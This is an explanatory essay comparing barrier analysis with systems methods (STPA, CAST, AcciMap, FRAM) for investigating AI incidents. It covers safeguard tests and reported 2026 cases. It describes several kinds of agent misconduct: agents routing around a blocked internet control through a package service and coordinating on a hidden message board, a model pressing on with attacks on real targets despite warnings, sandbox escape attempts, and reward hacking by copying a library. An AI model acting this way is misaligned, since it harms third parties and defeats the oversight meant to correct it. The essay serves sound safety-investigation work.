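After an incident, the company should test the failed barrier with the others set as they were that day. In the invented jailbreak, the input filter was on and the output filter was off. With the input filter on, there were 12 dangerous answers without the output filter and nine with it, so the output filter would have stopped about a quarter of the dangerous answers that reached it. An investigator who used the 90% figure would greatly overestimate how much the outage mattered.

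The company should also repeat each request many times, because the model's answers vary. It should change nothing else between the two halves of the test. If engineers restore the output filter and update the model on the same day, they can't tell which change affected the results.

A replay takes fewer resources than either of these tests because the company doesn't have to run the dangerous model again. Its inputs also come from a real attack instead of a tester's imagination. But the record can't change in response to the safeguard. Restarting a model from a recorded moment avoids this problem because the model chooses its next actions again.

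### Tests by governments and developers

In 2025, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute had the access they needed for tests of this kind. Anthropic gave them versions of its models that ranged from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, according to *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). They could also see the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they could tell a near miss from a request that the classifier had scored as harmless.

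The unprotected versions are an important baseline. If a model can't explain how to make a weapon even without safeguards, the useless answers it gives with filters on aren't evidence that the filters work.

The testers found several weaknesses before and after release, and one finding led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching a single fault. Anthropic's account is good evidence that outsiders can test one layer at a time. But Anthropic did not publish miss rates for the separate stages, so readers can't work out from the account how much protection each layer provided.

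More figures are available for the most serious case in the UK institute's July 2026 tests, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. Anthropic later restarted models from points in the recorded run. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, gives the results for the other models that Anthropic tested:

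| Model and starting point | What researchers added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, before the attack | Nothing | Began the attack in 83% of restarts |
| Three other models, similar conditions | Nothing | Began it in 0% to 13% |
| Mythos 5, before the attack | A warning that its actions could harm real people | Began it in 13% |
| Mythos 5, during the attack | Nothing | Stopped in 2% |
| Mythos 5, during the attack | Explicit evidence that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |

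These tests isolate the model's own restraint. Mythos 5 seems to have had less of it than the other models, since they faced similar conditions. A warning can support that restraint, but it isn't a barrier itself because it works only if the model heeds it. A warning before the attack prevented most attempts, while evidence that arrived during the attack made almost no difference.

Anthropic attributes this to "momentum". After several steps, the model treated its approach as sound because of its own progress notes, and it dismissed later evidence of harm.

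The UK institute's findings were less encouraging. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 continued its attacks even after being told repeatedly that the targets were real people with no connection to the test, often while acknowledging that it might cause harm. The difference from Anthropic's 13% may reflect when and how the model received the information. Anthropic's researchers put the early warning in the model's own notes, which may have influenced it more than a message from someone else would. A company therefore shouldn't assume that a warning from a monitoring program would work as well.

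Once an agent has started an attack, a barrier outside the model must be able to end the run. The institute had switched off Anthropic's classifiers, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes testing without such safeguards as standard practice for hacking evaluations. This leaves open whether the classifiers would have prevented an incident.

### OpenAI's tests of its production safeguards

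OpenAI tried to answer that question after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents had run without several safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and the company examined four of them afterwards:

| Safeguard | Kind of test | OpenAI's result |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for hacking requests | Evaluation of the classifiers | They would have flagged the high-risk answers in the hacking exercises |
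| Production harness and system prompt | New runs with both restored | Attacks on out-of-scope infrastructure "can drop" to less than 1% of the baseline |
| Action reviewer | Replay | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested |
| Expanded monitoring of agents' reasoning | Not described | It would have paged security staff more than a day before the breach |

A *harness* is the software that runs a model as an agent and connects it to tools. A *system prompt* contains the developer's standing instructions, which in this case were to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. The *action reviewer* is a second model that checks certain actions before the agent takes them.

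All four results come from OpenAI, which calls those for the harness and the reviewer preliminary. Greenblatt confirms that the outside investigation did not check them.

As in Anthropic's replay, a classifier that flags hacking would also flag an agent that stayed within the rules of the exercise, so the classifier result is the least informative.

Restoring the harness and system prompt produced the most impressive figure. The test used live agents, which could respond to the new conditions. However, OpenAI restored both at once, so either could have caused most of the effect. It refers to the harness of Codex, its coding product, in one passage and that of ChatGPT in another, and it doesn't name the model it tested. By 25 July it had stopped running the research model behind most of the attack, and a result from a less persistent model might not apply to that one.

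Test agents could also reason for longer, sometimes far longer, than OpenAI's products allow. Agents that could reason for longer were more likely to join the improvised message board, so a fair test of the harness would keep the reasoning limit the same in both halves.

Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a large group of agents. Suppose half of all agents attacked out-of-scope systems without the production safeguards, and 0.5% did so with them. Among 20,000 agents, that still leaves

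20,000 × 0.005 = 100 agents.

If those agents can share what they find, one success may be enough. The harness and prompt would then make an attack less likely, but OpenAI could not rely on them alone as a barrier.

The action reviewer comes closer to being a barrier because it can act before harm occurs. In OpenAI's product, it checks actions that need elevated permissions and either blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. A test with thousands of agents has no user to confirm actions, so OpenAI would have to block those actions instead. It would also have to ensure that the reviewer checks requests to shared services, such as the package service.

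### Why a replay can mislead

Engineers who replay an incident already know what the safeguard should catch, so success on the original case is weaker evidence that the safeguard works. OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight helped it improve its retrospective reviews, which now find more behaviour like that seen in the Hugging Face attack.

Suppose engineers try 20 versions of a monitor on the record of one attack, and each version has an independent one-in-ten chance of catching it. The probability that at least one succeeds is

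1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88, or 88%.

If the company reports only the successful version, its monitor will appear to work, although that version may miss nine out of ten similar attacks. OpenAI tested its current monitoring, not the version it had in July. It could provide better evidence by freezing the monitor's settings and then running it on incidents its engineers did not use to improve it, such as those Anthropic found.

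The engineers should also replay ordinary runs to count false alarms. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000 would produce about 20 false alarms among 20,000 agents, which may be manageable. If it wrongly flagged one in 20, it would produce about 1,000, and staff would probably start to ignore them.

Another problem is that a blocked agent, like a human attacker, may try something else. On 9 July OpenAI's outbound control refused an agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent went through the package service instead. A replay of that attempt would count as a success for the control. After the first blocked action, the rest of a record is a guess about what would have happened, so flagging 50 later actions doesn't show that a reviewer can stop 50 attacks.

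Replays can also make a safeguard look worse than it is. A reviewer that flags only one action in a hundred might still prevent the attack if all the others depend on that action. Investigators should therefore report the share of actions the safeguard flagged, which action it flagged first, and what the agent had already done by then.

Replaying a monitor also doesn't test how people would respond to its alerts. OpenAI's claim that its monitor would have paged staff more than a day before the breach covers only detection. On 19 July, responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. At that speed, the earlier page would have given them time to prevent the breach. But on 27 June, staff traced an alert to its source and let the run continue. If they had done the same in July, the earlier page would not have prevented the breach.

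To test its new 30-minute standard for responding to severe alerts, OpenAI could give recorded alerts to responders who don't know how the incident ended, then count how many decide to stop the run.

### METR's conditions for a root-cause investigation

A test may show that a safeguard would have worked without explaining why the model misbehaved, and the company needs that explanation to choose a lasting remedy. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of a model that deletes the code its developer uses to monitor it. A rule that blocks deletions until a person approves them should be enough if the model was confused and only trying to make the system faster, but a model trying to escape supervision would look for a way around the rule. A replay of the incident could show the rule blocking the deletion in both cases.

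METR wants AI companies to track incidents of this kind and investigate the worst ones in depth. It thinks independent researchers should lead these investigations or at least review them closely, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had already documented 44 incidents in a May 2026 report on agents that several large developers use internally.

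METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning changed, whether it deceived anyone and whether it might have done something worse in other circumstances. They should then look for the cause in the model's training and ask whether the company's planned remedies would address it. METR lists several kinds of access that investigators would need. The August investigation of OpenAI had only some of them:

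| Access | What investigators could learn | Available in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | Whether the behaviour recurs and whether one restored safeguard stops it | Not for the main model |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | What happened and which barriers the agents met | About 1,300 transcripts, many with parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | Why a safeguard was off or an alert led to no action | Nine researchers, but OpenAI's response was out of scope |
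| Searches of training data | How often similar behaviour occurred during training | Only OpenAI's own searches |
| Training ablations | Whether particular training data caused the behaviour | Outside the scope |

The transcripts matter because public data leaves out much of what an investigator needs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that such data excludes an agent's written reasoning and browser history, and recommends collecting activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools. The paper sorts possible causes into the system itself, the context in which it ran and the agent's misunderstandings. After marking a model's restraint as "overcome", an investigator could use these categories to explain why it failed.

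In an *ablation*, researchers leave out part of the training data, retrain the model and check whether its behaviour changes. METR describes ablations as helpful for an especially thorough investigation, but not as a minimum requirement.

OpenAI's searches show why ablations would be useful. Its researchers found an increase in probing, which training had sometimes rewarded. They also found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply. The rewards plausibly caused the increase in probing, but the model was also becoming more capable during the same period. Training a second version without the tasks that gave those rewards would help to separate the two explanations.

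One extra version might not be enough, because the difference could be within the usual variation between training runs, as it was for Anthropic's two versions of Mythos 5. Researchers might need to train several versions of each kind, which would be very expensive for a large model. They could start with smaller models, although a small model might not show the behaviour.

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one to publish the basic facts sooner. Its eight-week agreement with Anthropic allows more time than the six days its staff spent at OpenAI. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, the two sides can agree to extend the eight weeks, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators.

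Containment can conflict with these conditions. After the breach, OpenAI moved its research model into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. This was reasonable because the model had just attacked another company. But investigators can't test whether the action reviewer would have stopped that model unless OpenAI lets them run it again in a sealed environment.

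## What analyses of the whole system find that barrier analysis misses

Removal tests and replays show whether one safeguard worked, but the way a system's parts interact can cause an accident even when each part does what its designers specified. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, are the critics best known for this argument. An investigator who looks for a failed barrier in such an accident may find none or blame the wrong one.

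Suppose a delivery to the petrol tank is too large, and the level switch shuts the inlet valve in time. Pumps further up the pipeline keep running, so the pressure in the pipe rises and a relief valve opens as designed. Engineers installed the relief valve when the pipeline carried water, so it empties into a storm drain, and petrol reaches the river. The level switch worked, and the top event on the tank's bow-tie, petrol passing over the rim, never happened. The relief valve may have kept the pipe from bursting, though an investigator might blame it for the spill.

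OpenAI's agents found a similar gap in May 2026, two months before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had given them shared credentials for its package service to install software. According to OpenAI, the agents used those credentials to build their first message board, without exploiting any flaw in the service. A barrier analyst can correctly record the separation between runs as "bypassed", but an engineer testing the service for flaws could have found none and still missed the message board.

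### STPA in four steps

Leveson's alternative is *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which she and John Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook. Analysts using STPA look for commands that could be unsafe in some situation, whether or not anything is broken. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied it to a hypothetical AI company that lets an agent run research experiments on confidential code without knowing whether it can trust the agent. A weaker model and a second copy of the agent check its work, and a human auditor inspects anything suspicious. Developers called the *blue team* maintain these safeguards and can shut the agent down.

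The analysis has four steps:

1. Analysts list the *losses*, meaning outcomes that the people affected find unacceptable. Mylius lists six and concentrates on the unauthorised loss of intellectual property. Analysts then list the states of the system that could lead to a loss, such as "the agent sends confidential data to outsiders", and turn each one into a rule: the agent must not send confidential data to outsiders.
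2. They draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what can give commands to whom. A *controller* can be a person, a team or a program. The diagram also includes *feedback*, the information each controller receives about what it controls.
3. They check every command for *unsafe control actions*, which are the ways that giving it, or failing to give it, could lead to one of the dangerous states.
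4. They work out *loss scenarios*, the reasons why a controller might act unsafely or why a correct command might have no effect.

The handbook calls the dangerous states in the first step "hazards". They are closer to a bow-tie's top events, because on a bow-tie the hazard would be the agent.

In the third step, analysts consider four ways in which each command could be unsafe. Here they are for the blue team's power to shut the agent down:

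| Way the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The agent is sending code to outsiders and the team leaves it running |
| Given when it does harm | The team shuts the agent down although it has sent nothing |
| Given at the wrong time | The team shuts the agent down too late |
| Applied for the wrong length of time | The team keeps the agent off long after it has investigated and fixed the problem |

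Mylius then gives a loss scenario for the late shutdown. The blue team detects an attempt to send code out, but the company wants to finish an important piece of research. The team believes that closer monitoring will be enough, and the security staff lack the authority to overrule the research leaders. The decision-maker also underestimates the damage a leak would do. The agent keeps running and succeeds in sending the code out.

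This scenario requires no equipment failure. Mylius published it almost ten months before a similar event at OpenAI on 27 June 2026, when staff traced an alert to a test run and let the run continue. The comparison covers only the action, because OpenAI gives no reason for the advice to let the run continue.

### What the 2025 analysis found

The causes Mylius found included organisational ones, such as the security staff's lack of authority, and technical ones. For example, the software that passes work between the models might send a command to clear the agent's memory, but a bug could stop the command from working, and nothing would check that the memory was empty. Mylius argues that a safety case for this system would give more assurance if it dealt with these causes.

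That is a modest result, and Mylius states its limits. The system is imaginary, so no company's staff could correct the diagram. The analysis leaves out everything that happens before deployment. It traces the causes of only four unsafe control actions, which Mylius chose to show a range of problems, not for their importance. He doesn't claim that only STPA could have found these problems. He compares his findings with a published safety case for the same scenario, but that safety case is presented as a sketch, so finding gaps in it is weak evidence that STPA works better than other methods.

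The method is also laborious and gives no probabilities. Mylius numbers at least 24 commands, which makes at least 96 combinations to consider for one type of threat. He replies that analysts can begin with the losses they fear most, and that data on severe AI accidents are too sparse for reliable probabilities.

Mylius's best evidence on how much effort System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) takes is a trial at Google, where two engineers applied it part-time for five months. They found defects in the company's systems, and Google judged that doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Google made that judgment with hindsight, and Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, also co-wrote Google's account. Mylius recommends that an AI company run its own trial with one or two people and compare the problems they find with those its existing methods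 have already found.

### CAST and the restart of 7 July

*Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory* (CAST) is the version of the method for accidents that have already happened. Investigators start with the loss and the dangerous state that led to it, then draw the control structure as it was at the time. For each controller, they establish what it was responsible for, what it did, and why that seemed reasonable. The reasons usually involve the controller's *process model* (its picture of the thing it controls), the feedback it received, and the pressures on it. Investigators then look for faults that affect several controllers, such as two teams that each expect the other to raise the alarm. According to Mylius, people have used CAST on the Boeing 737 Max, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis.

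OpenAI's decision to resume its hacking evaluations on 7 July 2026 is a good candidate for CAST because it doesn't appear in a list of barriers. A barrier analyst would record the restrictions on the rebuilt package service as "held, then overcome" between 6 and 8 July, and would record nothing for the restart on 7 July.

In CAST terms, the command "resume the evaluations" was unsafe because it came while agents still had a way to reach the internet. Leaving the evaluations off would also have had a drawback, since OpenAI uses them to decide what safeguards its models need.

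The public record answers some of the questions a CAST investigator would ask:

| Question | What OpenAI has reported | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the restart? | No name or team | Whether anyone had clear authority to refuse it |
| What did they believe about the danger? | The evaluations resumed with the repairs in place, before the company understood the wider implications | Whether they thought the agents had lost every route to the internet |
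| What had other employees seen? | One team saw messages and forbidden internet access in late May, and responders saw the message board on 27 June | Whether either group tried to warn the leaders who handled the July outage, and who stopped the warning if so |
| What feedback was missing? | OpenAI's monitors of agents' reasoning didn't run on these evaluations | Whether anyone noticed the failed attempts of 6 July or read the old messages before the restart |
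| What pressures were they under? | Nothing about that day | Deadlines, staffing, and whether a delay would have held up other work |

The leaders' process model is probably the most important entry. They had evidence of an attack on a server, and the repairs suited that problem. The rebuild also cleared the message board, which OpenAI describes as a side effect. Responders had preserved the old service's storage, so they may still have had the messages, but the working system no longer contained the most visible sign of cooperation between agents. Someone who saw the problem as agents that had learned to look for a way out would have had reason to test whether the agents could escape again before restarting hundreds of difficult tasks.

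There is little evidence about pressure. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later sued OpenAI and, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, blamed the attack on a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Bonta's allegation concerns the company in general and doesn't establish why anyone approved this restart. OpenAI has acknowledged that its later security work, which included pausing some training, caused significant costs and delays, but nobody outside the company knows whether the cost of stopping affected the decision on 7 July.

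Investigators would need to interview the people involved to fill in the table. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's technical report contains no reasoning from its employees. The outside investigation doesn't include that reasoning either, because OpenAI's response was outside its scope.

Even this incomplete analysis suggests remedies that the barrier list does not. An engineer working from the list would repair the package service and tighten the outbound controls. An investigator using CAST would also recommend that reports from research teams reach whoever approves a restart, and that this person review what the agents have learned as well as the state of the servers. OpenAI now plans to specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but it still has to make sure that those people receive the relevant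 information.

### AcciMap and FRAM

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen developed the *AcciMap*, a diagram that arranges causes in layers. Physical events and the actions of people on the spot go at the bottom, the company's decisions above them, and government and society at the top. For the Hugging Face breach, the bottom layer would contain the agents' messages and the flaws they exploited. The middle would contain the restart and the reports that never reached the leaders, and the top would contain any relevant laws or gaps in the law. An AcciMap can show all of this on one page, but unlike a control structure, it doesn't distinguish commands from feedback.

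Analysts use Hollnagel's *Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (FRAM) to study ordinary variation in how people and machines work. They divide the work into functions and describe each function's input, output, preconditions, timing, resources and controls. They then look for variations that are harmless separately but dangerous in combination. In the chat assistant example, engineers might make the account monitoring more sensitive in the same week that two reviewers go on holiday. Both changes are normal, but together they could leave the remaining reviewers with so many alerts that they close most of them after a glance.

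Slater and Hill (2024) want to combine FRAM with the bow-tie in *Building Nonlinear, Systemic Bow Ties, Using Functional Barriers*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They treat each barrier as a FRAM function connected to the others. The connections matter because the failure of one barrier can increase the load on another. If the assistant's input filter stopped working, for example, more dangerous conversations would get through and the reviewers would have more alerts to read. An ordinary bow-tie would show the filter and the review as separate boxes, but would not show that a fault in one makes the other less reliable. Slater and Hill acknowledge that the combination is difficult, because people can read a bow-tie quickly while FRAM requires a much deeper analysis.

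### Comparing methods and analysts

*Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis* (Underwood and Waterson, 2014) is one of the few studies that compare methods of this kind. It analysed a 2007 train derailment at Grayrigg, in northern England, using AcciMap, STAMP (the theory of accidents behind STPA and CAST), and an investigation model based on the Swiss cheese model. Underwood and Waterson found that all three could take account of the wider system. The Swiss cheese model and AcciMap produced more compact diagrams, while STAMP expressed the ideas of systems theory more clearly. They concluded that the Swiss cheese model was still a reasonable choice.

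Their result counts against the claim that barrier-based methods cannot deal with organisations. But it comes from a single accident, and the same researchers applied every method, so what they noticed with one could have influenced how they used the others. A better test would be to give the same records to separate groups of investigators, each using a different method.

Such a test should also check whether investigators using the same method agree with one another. Suppose two of them each classify 50 barriers as either "overcome" or "other", and they agree on 40, or 80%. If both use "overcome" for 40 of the 50, they would agree fairly often even if they assigned the labels at random:

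0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, or 68%.

*Cohen's kappa* is a statistic that corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

(0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these two investigators agree much less than "80%" suggests. Mylius doesn't report having another analyst repeat his STPA, so nobody can calculate a kappa for it.

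Bow-tie analysts might do badly on this test because published guidance differs on what counts as a barrier or a good top event. Two competent analysts could therefore disagree about a missed fire alarm, with one calling it a failed barrier and the other calling it part of one.

Agreement among analysts doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Ten analysts who read only the incomplete first set of transcripts from the Hugging Face breach might all have reached the same wrong conclusion.

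### How barrier analysts can reply

A barrier analyst can fairly answer that a bow-tie can include organisations. Degradation factors can cover workload, poor training and commercial pressure. Methods such as Tripod Beta and BSCAT already trace a broken barrier back to management, and Schmitz and colleagues linked nine organisational factors to the barriers at Texas City.

Barriers also make it easier to assign repairs. Slater and Hill adopt the industry's practice of giving each barrier an owner, identified by role, who is responsible for making sure it works. If the chat assistant's output filter is off, its owner can turn it back on and test it. A CAST investigator might report "poor communication between research and security", which could be true and important without anyone knowing who should fix it or how to tell when it is fixed.

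A named barrier is easy to connect to a claim in a safety case, but STPA findings can be connected to claims too. Mylius outlines a safety case built from STPA, with claims that the company prevents each loss, then each dangerous state, then each unsafe control action. When an incident disproves an assumption, a reviewer can trace which claims depended on it. Such a safety case could become very long, and one built on a few important barriers would be easier to maintain.

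The reply mostly works for the 7 July restart. OpenAI could add a barrier that prevents a stopped evaluation from resuming until a named person has reviewed every open report about it and confirmed that the agents cannot escape. That barrier could stop the path by itself, and it would have an owner and a claim that an incident could test. A persistent barrier analyst might even have seen the need for it by asking why the new restrictions had seemed sufficient. But the analyst would have had to think of that question, whereas a CAST investigator routinely examines every important decision.

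The reply is weaker for the petrol in the storm drain. After the accident, an analyst can draw a new bow-tie for petrol leaving the pipeline and mark the missing barrier, but the original diagram would have given nobody a reason to look at the drain beforehand, because the overflow barriers were all sound. An analyst using STPA would have to consider whether shutting the inlet valve could ever be dangerous, and might then notice that the pumps could still be running.

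### When the model is both the hazard and a barrier

Bow-tie analysis is hardest to apply to the AI model itself. In OpenAI's tests, the models' hacking skill was part of the hazard, and their tendency to stay within their instructions was one of the barriers. Both came from training. A bow-tie barrier must not depend on the thing that has gone wrong, which is impossible here because the same network has to recognise the limits and keep to them.

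Training can also change several parts of the diagram at once. Suppose agents look for a way out of their sandbox in 100 runs a month. Their own restraint stops 90% of these attempts, and the sandbox stops 99% of the rest:

100 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.1 escapes a month.

The company then trains the agents to be more persistent and more skilled. They look for a way out in 300 runs, their restraint stops only 80% of the attempts, and the sandbox stops 95% of the rest:

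300 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 3 escapes a month.

Escapes are now 30 times as frequent. An analyst who noticed only the extra attempts would expect 0.3 escapes a month. The analyst could list "training that rewards cheating" as a degradation factor for the models' restraint, but that training also weakened the sandbox and made the threat more common. A bow-tie has no standard way to show that these three changes have one cause.

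Getting past one barrier can also weaken another for later runs, a loop that the strict rules for bow-ties exclude. This happened when OpenAI asked an agent, during training, to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw in the test, copied the original and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future.

A control structure can include this training loop, with the training process as the controller, the reward as its command and the grader's score as its feedback. An analyst using STPA would ask when giving or withholding a reward could be unsafe. Giving one could be unsafe if the agent copied its solution, for example, and withholding one could be unsafe if the agent correctly recognised that the task was impossible and stopped. In both cases the faulty process model is the assumption that a matching answer means honest work. OpenAI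 is now expanding its use of graders that check how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did.

STPA doesn't measure how strong a model's restraint is. Mylius applies it to the system around the model and leaves the model's inner workings to a separate field of research. An analyst could use the control structure to find that training had rewarded cheating, but not to work out whether restraint now stops 90% of attempts or 80%. To estimate that, researchers would have to use the same sandbox to test versions of the model from before and after the training.
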